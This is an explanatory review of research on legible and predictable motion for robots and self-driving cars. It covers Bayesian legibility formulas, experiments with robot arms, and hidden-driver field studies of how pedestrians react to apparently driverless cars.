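# Making an AI agent's intentions readable to the people who must coordinate with it

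## What it means for an agent's intentions to be readable

An AI agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, such as a robot arm that clears a table, a driverless car, or software that books travel. People who share space or work with an agent usually cannot inspect its internal workings, so they guess what it will do next from how it moves and from any lights, words or gestures its makers have added. The agent's intentions are readable when people guess correctly and early enough for the guess to be useful. "Intention" here means the goal the agent is pursuing and the action it is about to take towards that goal, with no claim about whether the agent has a mind.

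The simplest example is one pedestrian and one approaching car at a crossing without traffic lights. If the car is going to yield, by slowing or stopping to let her go first, her best action is to walk. Otherwise, her best action is to wait. The car's best action also depends on hers, because braking for someone who stays on the kerb wastes time and holding speed towards someone who steps out may kill her. In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) call this a space-sharing conflict, a situation in which an observer could reasonably conclude that two road users are heading for the same patch of road at the same time. They define it by what an observer can infer because the pedestrian and the car can each only infer what the other will do.

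The pedestrian needs to be almost certain that the car will stop before she steps out. Suppose that waiting takes *d* seconds, that a collision would be as bad for her as losing *C* seconds, and that she thinks the car will keep going with probability *p*. Stepping out has an expected loss of *pC* seconds, so she should do it only if *p* is below *d/C*. If the wait is five seconds and a collision is as bad as losing fifty thousand seconds, *p* must be below one in ten thousand.

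The idea of measuring everything in seconds comes from the model that *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) applies to the same encounter. The model is based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but it lets the players choose repeatedly as the gap closes. On each turn, the pedestrian and the car simultaneously choose slow or fast, and they can communicate only through their speed. In the solution, each player's probability of slowing on a given turn rises towards one half as they get closer. Once only one of them slows, the uncertainty ends and the other goes first.

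Until then, a car that follows this strategy is unreadable by design. Soni and Fox want this because pedestrians who learn that a car always yields can walk out in front of it every time, and the car may never get anywhere. So even in this simple case, it is not obvious that an agent should always make its intentions plain.

Doubt can also be harmful in itself. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) describes a one-shot crossing game in which the payoffs depend partly on what each side expects of the other. The game's equilibria are pairs of strategies that neither side would abandon alone. As the pedestrian becomes more uneasy about crossing, the equilibria in which she might cross disappear, until only those in which she waits remain.

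### From action to goal and from goal to action

Observers infer goals from actions and actions from goals. *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007) illustrates this with a friend in a kitchen. If you see her at work and conclude that she is making coffee, you can expect a cup of coffee shortly. You can also expect her to fetch water and heat it. People make both kinds of inference at once and use each to correct the other. If she reaches for the tea bags, you revise your guess about her goal. At the crossing, the pedestrian sees the car slow and infers that it is letting her pass. From that she infers that it will stop short of her and stay there until she is clear.

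Neither inference follows from the evidence alone. Your friend could make coffee in countless ways, and pouring water into a cup might serve to fill the cup, empty the bottle or measure the water. A slowing car might be yielding, parking or breaking down. An observer needs a further assumption to choose among the possibilities, and Csibra and Gergely argue that an important one is the principle of rational action. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) sets out a version in which a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal under the circumstances. An observer can use the principle to infer the goal that would make sense of an action, or to predict which action would reach a known goal most efficiently.

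Studies of infants suggest that people reason like this from very early on. Csibra, Gergely and their collaborators repeatedly showed babies an animation of a small circle jumping over a rectangle to reach a large circle, then removed the rectangle. Babies of nine and twelve months looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it took the now-clear straight path, which suggests that the needless jump surprised them. Csibra and Gergely report in *Teleological understanding of actions* that infants extend this reasoning to robots and even boxes, and that when an agent jumps for no visible reason, one-year-olds infer that something out of sight is in its way. Gergely and Csibra (2003) argue in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* that none of this requires infants to attribute thoughts to anything. Likewise, a pedestrian can read a car's intentions without forming a view on whether it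 has a mind.

The principle fails, though, when observers do not know what constrains the actor. People can also read one another by asking what they would do in the other's place, but Csibra and Gergely point out that this works only for actors sufficiently like the observer. A self-driving car is too different from a person for this to work. It may brake for something that no human driver would count as an obstacle, and a pedestrian who looks for the obstacle will not find it. She is worse off than the baby watching the jumping circle, because she cannot be sure that there is anything to find.

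### Three properties and one crossing

Behaviour is legible when an observer who does not know the agent's goal can infer it quickly and correctly from the agent's actions. It is predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The distinction comes from the roboticists Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, who also give legibility a mathematical form. They compare the two properties to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly for a reader, but in a diary they fall back on habit. A friend who opened the diary would expect a scrawl and be surprised by neat writing.

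Dragan and Srinivasa grant that expected behaviour is clear when only one goal could explain what the agent is doing. When several goals could explain it, the ordinary, efficient action often fits more than one, and the agent may have to do something slightly odd to show which it is pursuing.

The vocabulary in this field is confusing. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) uses "explicable" for behaviour that matches expectations and "predictable" for the narrower case of behaviour after which only one continuation is plausible. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) divides the terms in much the same way. Behaviour can match expectations without being predictable in this narrower sense. For example, a pedestrian who knows that a car is yielding may still not know whether it will stop at the line or crawl until she is across,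 because neither would surprise her. "Expectation-matching" is the safer term for the broad sense.

Robotics research has focused less on written rules. Behaviour is rule-correct when it complies with the applicable rule, whatever people nearby expect. For example, the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 46.61.235 Crosswalks* (2023) requires a driver to stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk and stay stopped while she is on the driver's half of the road or within one lane of it. According to WSU Police's plain-language version, *Crosswalk Safety*, drivers may go once she is more than one lane beyond their half. On a street with one lane each way, a driver must therefore wait for a pedestrian who starts from the car's side to reach the far kerb.

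Now suppose the car starts moving as soon as she has cleared its lane. This is illegal, but the movement is easy to read because the way ahead is open and the car is starting to drive forward. Where drivers habitually do this, she also expects it.

Or suppose that the car holds its speed until the usual braking point and then stops at the line. This is lawful, and anyone who knew that the car was going to yield would have expected it. But the behaviour isn't legible, because for most of the approach a car that is going to stop looks the same as one that is not, and the pedestrian finds out late.

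The car could solve that problem by dropping to half speed eighty metres before the crossing, much earlier than most drivers would. The pedestrian could then tell early that it is going to let her cross, and the crosswalk statute doesn't forbid such caution. But slowing so early is unusual, so a driver behind the car may be surprised to find himself braking there, even though he knows there is a crossing ahead.

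A car can also obey the rule without making its intentions clear. Suppose it stops thirty metres short of the crossing and stays there. This satisfies the crosswalk statute, which sets no stopping distance, but few people would expect a yielding car to stop so far back. The pedestrian can see no reason for the stop, so she cannot tell whether the car is yielding, waiting for something else or stuck. In traffic, this is called the halting problem, which is unrelated to the computing problem of the same name.

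What counts as following the rules varies from place to place, and sometimes within a single rule. Under Britain's Highway Code, as reprinted in *pedestrian crossings rules 191 to 199*, drivers "should" give way to a pedestrian waiting at a zebra crossing and "must" give way once she has moved onto it. A car that drives past a waiting pedestrian has ignored the advice without breaking the requirement, and few pedestrians will think of that distinction while they wait.

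### Signals and their readers

An implicit signal is information that an action itself carries, as when a car slows early or edges forward. An explicit signal is a light, sound, word, display or gesture added in order to communicate. Markkula and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the behaviour also changes the road user's own movement or perception. Braking does, so it is implicit, while sounding a horn does not, so it is explicit. Under their definitions a signal need not be intentional, so a car that slows for a pothole still signals to a pedestrian, falsely, that it is giving way.

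Self-driving cars lack some of the implicit signals that people rely on. When a driver turns her head to look at a pedestrian, he can see that she is looking at him. A car's sensors do not usually turn towards what they detect, so they give no such signal. One proposed substitute is an external display, or eHMI (external human-machine interface), which signals the vehicle's state or intention to other road users.

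Explicit signals also have a weakness, because the same signal can mean different things. Markkula and colleagues collect behaviours from earlier research in which drivers flash their headlights either to let someone else go first or to announce that they are going first themselves. Only a convention can settle which meaning applies, and a convention works because each party expects the others to follow it. Rules sometimes restrict signals too. The Highway Code tells drivers not to wave to pedestrians at a zebra crossing, and it warns them not to harass people on a crossing by edging forward, even though edging forward is one of the clearest signals a car can give.

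A signal also has to reach the right person. A passenger in a robotaxi has chosen the service and may have a screen that explains the stop. A worker beside a robot arm can learn how it usually moves over several weeks. The pedestrian is a bystander, someone who encounters a machine without having chosen to use it, and she may never have seen one before. Researchers study how bystanders react through hidden-driver studies, field experiments in which a person disguised as a car seat drives a car that appears to be driverless.

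Drivers behind the car also need to read its intentions. Under the Washington statute, a driver approaching from behind may not overtake a car that has stopped to let a pedestrian cross. His legal duty thus depends on why the car in front has stopped. He has to work this out from behind, where he can't see a display on the front bumper and may not be able to see the pedestrian either.

### Safety and explanation are different things

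An agent can be safe without being readable. The review *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that treat pedestrians as moving obstacles. These robots avoid collisions tolerably well but tend to block people's paths. They also fall into what roboticists call the reciprocal dance, in which a robot's move surprises a person, the robot fails to anticipate the person's reaction, and the two dodge back and forth, neither able to tell what the other will do. An agent can also be readable but unsafe, like a car whose acceleration towards an occupied crossing makes clear what it is going to do.

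Confusing legibility with explanation is a subtler mistake. *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), a review, treats legibility and explainability as similar because both reduce ambiguity about an agent's goals. Both do, and an explanation that arrives in time, such as "waiting for a cyclist" on a panel by the headlights, is an explicit signal. But much of what people call explanation comes afterwards, from a log or an engineer. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that legibility is most useful while the action is under way, since the outcome often reveals the goal. A company might be able to account for every metre of its car's approach to a crossing, but the pedestrian would still have had to decide whether to cross without that account.

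Often a single action shows an agent's goal early, matches what people expect and obeys the written rule, so the agent's designers don't have to choose among these three properties. The harder question, for robot arms and robotaxis as much as for software agents, is when the three conflict and which one an agent acting among people should then give up.

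## A robot arm reaching for one of two objects

No written rule governs how to reach for a cup, so for a robot arm at a table, the only conflict among the three properties is between showing a goal early and moving as people expect. In the standard case, two objects stand close together and a person has to work out which one the arm will take, perhaps so that she can take the other. The straight lines to the two objects start out almost the same, so she learns little from the first part of an ordinary reach. If the arm first swings out to the right on its way to the object on the right, she can tell sooner, though the reach looks a little odd.

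Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa expressed this mathematically in 2013, and Dragan and Srinivasa gave a fuller version in 2014. Many later researchers have used their formulas or compared new methods against them.

### From a cost to a probability

The model starts with a cost, C, that the observer expects the robot to keep low. C is based only on her expectations, so it doesn't include the robot's real costs, such as wear on its motors. If she expects the hand to take the shortest route, C is the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly used half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement, in their experiments. This also favours a smooth, straight reach.

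A path's predictability, in the broad sense of how well it matches expectations, is exp(−C), where C is the path's cost. It is highest for the lowest-cost path and falls exponentially as cost rises.

Legibility needs the opposite inference, from the movement to the goal. Suppose that the observer has seen the hand travel from its start S to a point Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability she gives to a goal G is proportional to her prior belief in G, written P(G), times the probability of seeing this stretch of path if G were the goal. To find the second quantity, the model considers every route from S to G and asks what share of them begins with the stretch she has seen, counting each route in proportion to exp(−C) so that wasteful ones matter little. Nobody can easily add up every route, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum by a constant times the value for the cheapest route. The cost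 of the stretch already seen is the same for every goal and cancels out. That leaves:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here V_G(Q) is the cost of the lowest-cost route from Q to G. A goal therefore becomes more probable when the hand's movement has reduced the remaining cost of reaching it more than the remaining cost of reaching the other goals.

For example, suppose the hand starts at (0, 0) and the objects are at (3, 4) and (−3, 4), each 5 units away. The cost is path length, and the observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be reaching for either object. If the hand moves one unit straight towards the right-hand object, it is 4 units from that object and about 4.82 from the other, and the formula gives the right-hand object a probability of 0.69. If the hand instead moves one unit sideways, to (1, 0), it gets only 0.53 units closer to the right-hand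 object but 0.66 units further from the left-hand one, and the probability is 0.77.

| | Straight to the right-hand object | One unit sideways, then straight |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right-hand object after 1 unit | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| After 2 units | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| After 3 units | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Length of the whole path | 5 | 5.47 |
| Predictability, exp(−C) | 0.0067 | 0.0042 |

The sideways start helps early or not at all. By the third unit the straight path is slightly ahead, simply because the hand is nearer the object. The legibility score therefore favours early moments. It is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal over the whole reach, and each moment has a weight such as T − t, where T is the length of the movement in time and t is the time elapsed:

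legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

To produce a legible reach, the planner starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise this score. The resulting motion is exaggerated, much as animators exaggerate movement to make a character's intentions clear, although nobody programmed the exaggeration in. The closer together the objects are, the more the path bends. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend to either side would suggest that the arm is reaching for a neighbouring object. If there is an obstacle nearby, the planner will move the hand closer to it than people expect to make the two goals easier to tell apart.

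### HERB and the missing expectation

To test the two scores, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos. Each video showed a dot, a person with their head cropped out, or HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. Viewers who knew the goal imagined and drew the reach they expected, then watched a video and rated how well it matched. Others, who did not know the goal, stopped the video as soon as they thought they could tell what it was.

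On average, the results fit the theory's predictions, but the effects were small. Viewers rated the predictable reach 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale of how well it matched their expectations. On a measure that combined speed and correctness, the legible reach scored 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation between answers on each measure.

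HERB was the exception, because its predictable reach matched people's expectations no better than its legible one. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five new people to describe how HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. The first expected it to come in from the right, thinking its hand was too big and would otherwise knock over the other object. The second also expected it to come from the right, but thought it would do so because a robot would be more careful than a human. The third expected it to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments. The fourth thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

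Five people is a very small sample, but the drawings from the main experiment had already split between straight lines and paths closer to the legible one. It seems that no single C described what people expected of HERB. People know what a human arm can do, and a dot has no joints, but they have to guess at the constraints of an unfamiliar robot. HERB's legible reach was still clearer than its predictable one, presumably because a swing away from the wrong object is informative under almost any idea of what an efficient robot would do.

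The 2014 paper reports the result for the human reach as support for the theory, but the adjusted p-value it gives is 0.28, which would not support it. This looks like a misprint, perhaps for 0.028, but the paper gives no test statistic for that comparison, so the figure is hard to check. If 0.28 is right, the predictability score worked only for the dot.

### How odd a reach can get

The formula is flawed because the cost of the path so far cancels out, so the observer in the model ignores wasted movement. If the hand in the example above kept going sideways to (10, 0), well past both objects, the formula would still give the right-hand one a probability above 0.99. A real person would probably think by then that the robot was broken or was reaching for something else. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with their squared-speed cost and two goals, the planner can keep raising the legibility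 score indefinitely by pushing the path further out.

They fix this by limiting how unpredictable the path can be. The planner may consider only paths whose cost C is at most some number β. They call these paths a trust region because it is where they trust the model of the observer.

They tested seven limits, again with the dot as the robot, on another 320 recruits, 297 of whom gave usable answers. β ran from the minimum, which allows only the predictable path, up to 320. Legibility rose at first and was highest at β = 40, and this time the effect was much larger, explaining about 20% of the variation. They had predicted that legibility would then fall, but it did not fall significantly. In the individual answers for the largest β, people tended either to decide almost immediately or to wait until the end, so the measure missed any confusion in between.

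A follow-up showed 90 people only the first half of each reach. Viewers were more confident and more often right at β = 40 than at either extreme. At β = 320 they were also much more willing to believe that the robot was going for neither object. The paper again seems to give a wrong p-value. It reports a significant difference in confidence with p = 0.45, which is inconsistent with its *t* statistic of 2.43 on 57 degrees of freedom. A value of 0.045 would make sense after the correction for multiple comparisons. The abstract of the original conference paper, *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), also describes the fall in confidence outside the trust region as significant.

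The value of 40 is meaningful only for that scene and cost function. Designers would have to find β again for each robot and perhaps each observer. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect, for instance, that people tolerate less oddness from a human arm, since viewers of the exaggerated human reach guessed correctly but late. The general pattern probably does carry over. A bend to the right is informative because the observer expects a straight line and can see a reason for the departure. Once the movement is so strange that she stops looking for a reason among the objects on the table, exaggerating it further doesn't help.

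### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a real robot rather than watch one on video. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so the person could start as soon as they knew which cup the robot was reaching for. Each participant filled four orders with each of three kinds of robot motion. The third order was the main test because its two possible cups stood close together and far from the robot.

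On that order, people identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. On the first order, where the cups were far apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well.

Although 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner, the saving in total time was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Video recordings suggested this was because some people guessed the cup early and began collecting ingredients, but then looked back at the robot to make sure. Evidently, people can guess an agent's goal without being willing to rely on the guess, even when the worst outcome is a trip to the wrong bin.

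The third kind of motion was "functional", meaning that the robot reached the cup without hitting anything but its planner ignored anyone watching. People did far worse with it than with the other two and liked it less. One said the robot had "tricked me". But the planner uses random sampling and produces a different path each time, and the researchers deliberately picked the least legible of a small set. So the study shows how much harm an unlucky path can do and probably exaggerates the harm from a typical one. The comparison between legible and predictable motion doesn't have this problem.

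In the questionnaires, people tended to rate the legible motion as matching their expectations better than the predictable motion did, even though they had practised with the predictable kind. Some described the straight reach as inefficient or wrongly said that it had first headed for the other cup. Dragan and colleagues then showed the two motions to 16 people online who were not doing the tea task. These people chose the predictable motion as the closer match to their expectations about 70% of the time. People seem to come to think of a movement as natural when it makes their work easier. This is good news for designers of legible robots, but it also means that asking people whether a robot behaved as expected may partly measure whether the job went well.

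In a later study, *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot control an arm together. The robot guesses where the person is trying to move the arm, then moves it in a way that shows the guess. This legible motion reduced users' effort by 27%, since they could see when the guess was right and let the robot take over. But it also made the task take 12% longer, 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91.

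### Straight reaches that are just as clear

In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues had 30 people watch a real Baxter, a two-armed robot built to work near humans. Fifteen cups stood in a row, ten of them possible targets, and people turned a pointer towards the cup they thought the robot was reaching for. People settled on the right cup fastest when the hand moved in a straight line with the gripper pointing at the target. An exaggerated curve with the gripper also pointing at the target came second, but the difference was never statistically significant. The gripper's direction mattered more, as people took significantly longer when the hand followed the same straight line with the gripper pointing down.

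The hardest path to read was the one that changed the joint angles least. It is efficient for the robot's motors, but the hand often overshot the cup and had to come back. People got better at reading this path with practice but still did worse with it than with the others.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that curves become confusing when there are many possible targets. The original formula leads to the same conclusion. If we add a third object at (9, 4) to the earlier example, moving one unit sideways makes the new object the most probable goal, at 0.53, with the true goal at 0.36. Moving one unit straight ahead keeps the true goal most probable, at 0.43. So the Baxter result is evidence against exaggerating habitually, but it doesn't show how well a path optimised for those ten cups would have done.

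Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) used only two objects in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, so crowding can't explain their results. They first had fourteen volunteers reach for one of two bottles, normally and then while trying to make their choice as clear as possible by movement alone (half did it in the opposite order). When trying to be clear, the volunteers hardly exaggerated their movements. They moved more slowly, taking 750 milliseconds instead of 650, opened their hands earlier in the reach and often changed their grip. Two participants in the pilot study did make large, sweeping movements, but they already knew the research.

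Kebüde and colleagues then gave these cues to a simulated arm and had 30 people guess its target from videos. The score was the fraction of the video a viewer needed to guess correctly, with a wrong guess counting as the whole video. With no cues, the score averaged 0.53. Exaggeration alone worsened it to 0.63, while a slower movement with a changed grip improved it to 0.46. All four cues together gave the best score, 0.44, so exaggeration did no harm when combined with the others. The researchers point out that a flat video conceals depth and that they bent the path in only one direction. Both explanations are reasonable, but viewers in the original experiments also watched videos.

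Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, compared several ways of generating motion and found that their relative merits depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. According to Kebüde and colleagues, that study showed that simple, straight movements can be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot is.

These experiments all compare particular paths, whereas Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, checked how well ten legibility scores from the literature agreed with people's guesses about a fixed set of reaches. With 640 viewers and eight reaches, the correlations were mostly around 0.5. These figures may overstate the agreement because the test included clips of different lengths. People guess better when they have seen more of a reach, so any score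 that rises along the path will agree with their guesses to some extent. In a second test, with 102 viewers, the Dragan score wrongly rated a straight reach as more legible than a curved one. That test had only two reaches, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

On this evidence, legibility and predictability can conflict, as originally claimed, but the conflict is often avoidable. A robot may be able to show its goal by how it points its gripper or which grip it chooses, without taking an unexpected route.

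### Learned motion and human corrections

Researchers have also begun to train robots to move legibly from examples. Several recent systems use diffusion models, which generate a path by refining random noise step by step until it resembles the paths in their training data. An earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, imitates the most legible movements in a set of demonstrations. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) made the degree of legibility adjustable. They generated many curved paths to each target, ranked them by a legibility score and trained one model to produce a path for any requested rank, from −1 for the most ambiguous to 1 for the most legible. A second model turns the path into robot actions. They argue that it may be useful for a robot to move very clearly when cooperating, quickly when time is short,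 and ambiguously when facing an opponent.

In simulated reaching for one of two blocks, the new system did about as well as Legibility Diffuser at the most legible setting, and its score changed smoothly with the setting. The score came from a formula based on where the hand was relative to the two blocks, and no human watched the movements. Wallkotter and colleagues found that such formulas agree only moderately with people's judgments.

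The dial also treats predictable motion as the midpoint between ambiguous and legible. Since the labels are ranks, zero marks the path of middling legibility, which need not be the one people expect. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) treats predictability and legibility as separate styles, which seems closer to the original theory. It also criticises Legibility Diffuser for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and for needing hand-tuned weights, which is the same problem as choosing β.

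Legible motion might also help people supervise robots, because they could spot a mistake sooner. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person watched an arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes and could push it towards the right hole if it was going wrong. The robot was either competent, heading for the right hole in 75% of trials, or incompetent, doing so in 25%. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

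Legibility did not significantly affect how well people judged whether the robot needed correcting, but competence did. People failed to correct about 11% of the incompetent robot's mistakes but only 3% of the competent robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in about 10% of the competent robot's good trials, compared with 2% of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

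With only ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from legibility. The timing of the corrections may also explain the result. With both legible and predictable motion, people waited on average until the robot had covered at least 84% of its path before correcting it. By then even an ordinary reach has usually made its target clear, so showing the target earlier could make little difference. Legible motion is also meant to help people tell one target from another, but in half of the planned failures the robot missed the holes altogether, so there was no target to recognise.

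### A known set of goals and a known observer

That last difficulty comes from the formula, which divides all of the observer's belief among a fixed list of goals. The list has no entry for "something else", so the formula could not represent what the viewers at β = 320 were thinking. The list is easy to write for two cups on a table, but harder for a kitchen counter. *Through the Clutter* (2024) compared two legible planners and found that when there were few objects, they did about equally well and viewers were quite certain of the target. For a harder test, it used a scene with 20 objects and didn't tell people which ten the robot would reach for.

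It is sometimes unclear what kind of thing belongs on the list. Someone who meets a robot in a hallway may care only about which side it will pass on, not where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that showing the passing side will help people more than showing the destination.

The model also assumes that the robot knows what its observer expects. HERB's designers did not know this. Two possible remedies are to learn C from each person's demonstrations and to let people get used to the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa think that both will be necessary, since familiarity helped in their preliminary work but had severe limits when the motion was less natural.

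The robot also needs to know what the observer can see. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa note in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods implicitly assumed an all-seeing observer, and they instead plan the motion for a particular point of view. In the second test by Wallkotter and colleagues, the viewing angle changed how often people guessed the target correctly, but most of the scoring methods gave a reach the same score from every angle. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni point out in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* that a robot waiter's informative movements don't help if they happen outside the customer's field of view.

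A motion planned to be clear from one person's position may be unclear from another's. *Legibot* (2024) filmed a service robot's paths from the positions of two observers, but its main hypothesis predicted clearer motion only for the observer the path was planned for. At a small table, a swing to the right can be obvious to someone sitting opposite the robot, while someone at the right-hand end sees only a hand coming slightly closer.

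## Pedestrians meeting a car with a hidden driver

In 2015, California still required a human operator in the driver's seat of every self-driving car on its public roads, which made it hard to study how pedestrians would cope with a driverless car. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues got around this in *Ghost Driver* (2016) by disguising the operator as the seat.

### A driver dressed as a seat

The researchers built a hollow car seat from wire mesh and papier-mâché, pulled an ordinary seat cover over it and put the driver inside. He looked out through black see-through fabric, wore black gloves and held the bottom of the steering wheel, where people outside could not see his hands. The idea for the disguise came from a YouTube prank. They also added a laser scanner, radars and cameras as props to make the car, an electric Volkswagen Golf, look self-driving, along with stickers that read "Stanford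 Autonomous Car".

The researchers took the car to two places on the Stanford campus over three days: a car park exit, where cars must stop for people on the pavement, and a traffic circle busy with cyclists. At the exit, a coordinator watched for approaching pedestrians and radioed their direction and speed to the driver, so that the car would arrive just as they were about to cross. Cameras recorded 67 people, 49 at the exit and 18 at the circle, and interviewers questioned 30 people afterwards.

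Rothenbücher and colleagues call this a breaching experiment, a method associated with the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which the experimenter breaks a norm that people take for granted and watches how they respond. People may look to others for a sign that something odd is going on, try to repair the situation with a joke, or become embarrassed or angry. Here the norm was that a car has a driver. The researchers expected that at an ordinary crossing a pedestrian and a driver would make eye contact, the driver would indicate whether he was giving way, and the pedestrian would walk or wait accordingly. They expected this exchange to break down when no driver was visible, and thought people might search for him, stare at his seat or ask one another where he was.

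People looked for the driver, but most then crossed as usual. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of the car. Of the 30 interviewees, 24 said they noticed that there was no driver, and 26 thought the car was driving itself. At least two people therefore thought the car was driving itself without having noticed that there was no driver, so the stickers and sensors probably helped convince people. When asked whether the car had done what they expected, 19 of the 22 who answered said yes.

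### The stopped car that started again

On the first day, the hidden driver drove cautiously. On the second, he approached faster, stopped later, and briefly started moving again as the pedestrian was about to cross. The researchers wanted to imitate a car that detects pedestrians unreliably.

This time some people slowed down or stopped, searched again for a driver and watched the car's movements for clues. One described waiting to see what the car would do, trying to cross, and stopping again because "it intended to start". Both people who walked around the car did so on this day, after looking for a driver who could clear up the confusion. Still, nearly everyone was forgiving. The one person who seemed upset said a human driver would have provoked a much worse reaction.

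The first day was an easy test because the rule at the exit required the car to stop, people expected it to stop, and it did. A pedestrian could have predicted the stop from the layout of the car park, without reading the car's approach. The false start on the second day was unlawful and unexpected, and it contradicted the signal the car had just given by stopping. People were evidently watching the car's motion, since they reacted when it changed, but they could no longer tell what it meant.

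It is hard to say how much the missing driver contributed to this, because Rothenbücher and colleagues did not repeat the false start with the driver in plain view. A car that lurched forward with a visible driver would have made people hesitate too. They also don't report how many of the 67 met the car on each day or how many hesitated, so the study gives no rate of confusion.

### The Netherlands, Mexico and a crosswalk in everyday traffic

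The next studies used the costume abroad, and researchers in Nottingham later used the method to test displays on the outside of a car. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li, Currano and colleagues, 2020) reports a field study with 130 people in the Netherlands that compared the hidden-driver car with a normal one, a comparison missing at Stanford. Pedestrians behaved differently when they met the hidden-driver car. Groups looked at it for longer than lone pedestrians did, but the reverse was true for the normal car.

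A plausible explanation is that people walking together usually rely on each other for some of the watching, while an empty driver's seat gives them something to talk about. If so, a long look at a driverless car may reflect curiosity more than trouble telling what it will do, so researchers should be careful about using looking time to measure confusion.

Li and colleagues also showed videos of hidden-driver cars to 101 people online. Fewer of them believed the car was autonomous than in the field. The only significant predictor of belief was noticing that no driver was visible, which suggests that sensors and stickers alone would not have been enough.

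Reactions also differed by place. According to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*, the team began working abroad after finding that people in the San Francisco Bay Area were used to seeing autonomous cars. One person in the Netherlands called the car "creepy" and talked about trying to run away from it. In Mexico City, some pedestrians nudged their friends towards the car or walked directly in front of it. In Colima, a more rural part of Mexico, people were more sceptical and more likely to let the car go first.

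Moore, Currano and colleagues (2019) make the strongest claim for motion alone, concluding in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* that a car's motion may be all the signal pedestrians need in routine encounters. Their hidden-driver car stopped at a crosswalk in everyday traffic and gave no other signal, and every pedestrian crossed in front of it. Some were surprised, while others did not notice that the car looked autonomous. According to a companion video, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), people crossed with little hesitation and most paid little attention to the car's unusual appearance.

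### How often drivers signal today

That conclusion fits what people do around ordinary cars. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, watched pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. In 701 interactions, they recorded no horn use and two headlight flashes. Of the 475 drivers with data on hand gestures, 19 (4%) made one. About 6% of pedestrians gestured, although 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, likewise found from video of busy traffic that explicit signals were "rare to non-existent" and that how vehicles moved mattered more.

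The 4% figure, though, includes drivers who were not giving way and so had little reason to wave anyone across. Drivers had priority at five of the six sites, and across all six, vehicles slowed for the pedestrian in only 180 of the 701 interactions. If all 19 gestures came from drivers who slowed, the rate among those drivers would be roughly 10% to 15%, which is still a small minority but well above 4%.

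The sites also had speed limits of about 50 kilometres an hour. Lee and colleagues warn that explicit signals may be more common on slower roads, at close range, or when two road users are each waiting for the other. The Stanford car park exit was much more like those situations than like the roads in Lee's study, so the rarity of signals on the faster roads does not by itself explain why people at Stanford managed without them.

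### The dispute over eye contact

Lee and colleagues left eye contact out of their observations, although it is the cue people most often say a driverless car lacks. They tried to record it in their pilot observations but dropped it because they could not be certain when it had happened. Instead, they asked pedestrians about it after they had crossed. Of those questioned, 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they intended to cross, and 27% said the driver had returned it. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

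Lee and colleagues treat 27% as low, but if a quarter of pedestrians rely on eye contact, a driverless car removes a cue that many people use every day. Pedestrians may also report eye contact when they only looked at the windscreen, so asking them cannot settle whether they rely on it.

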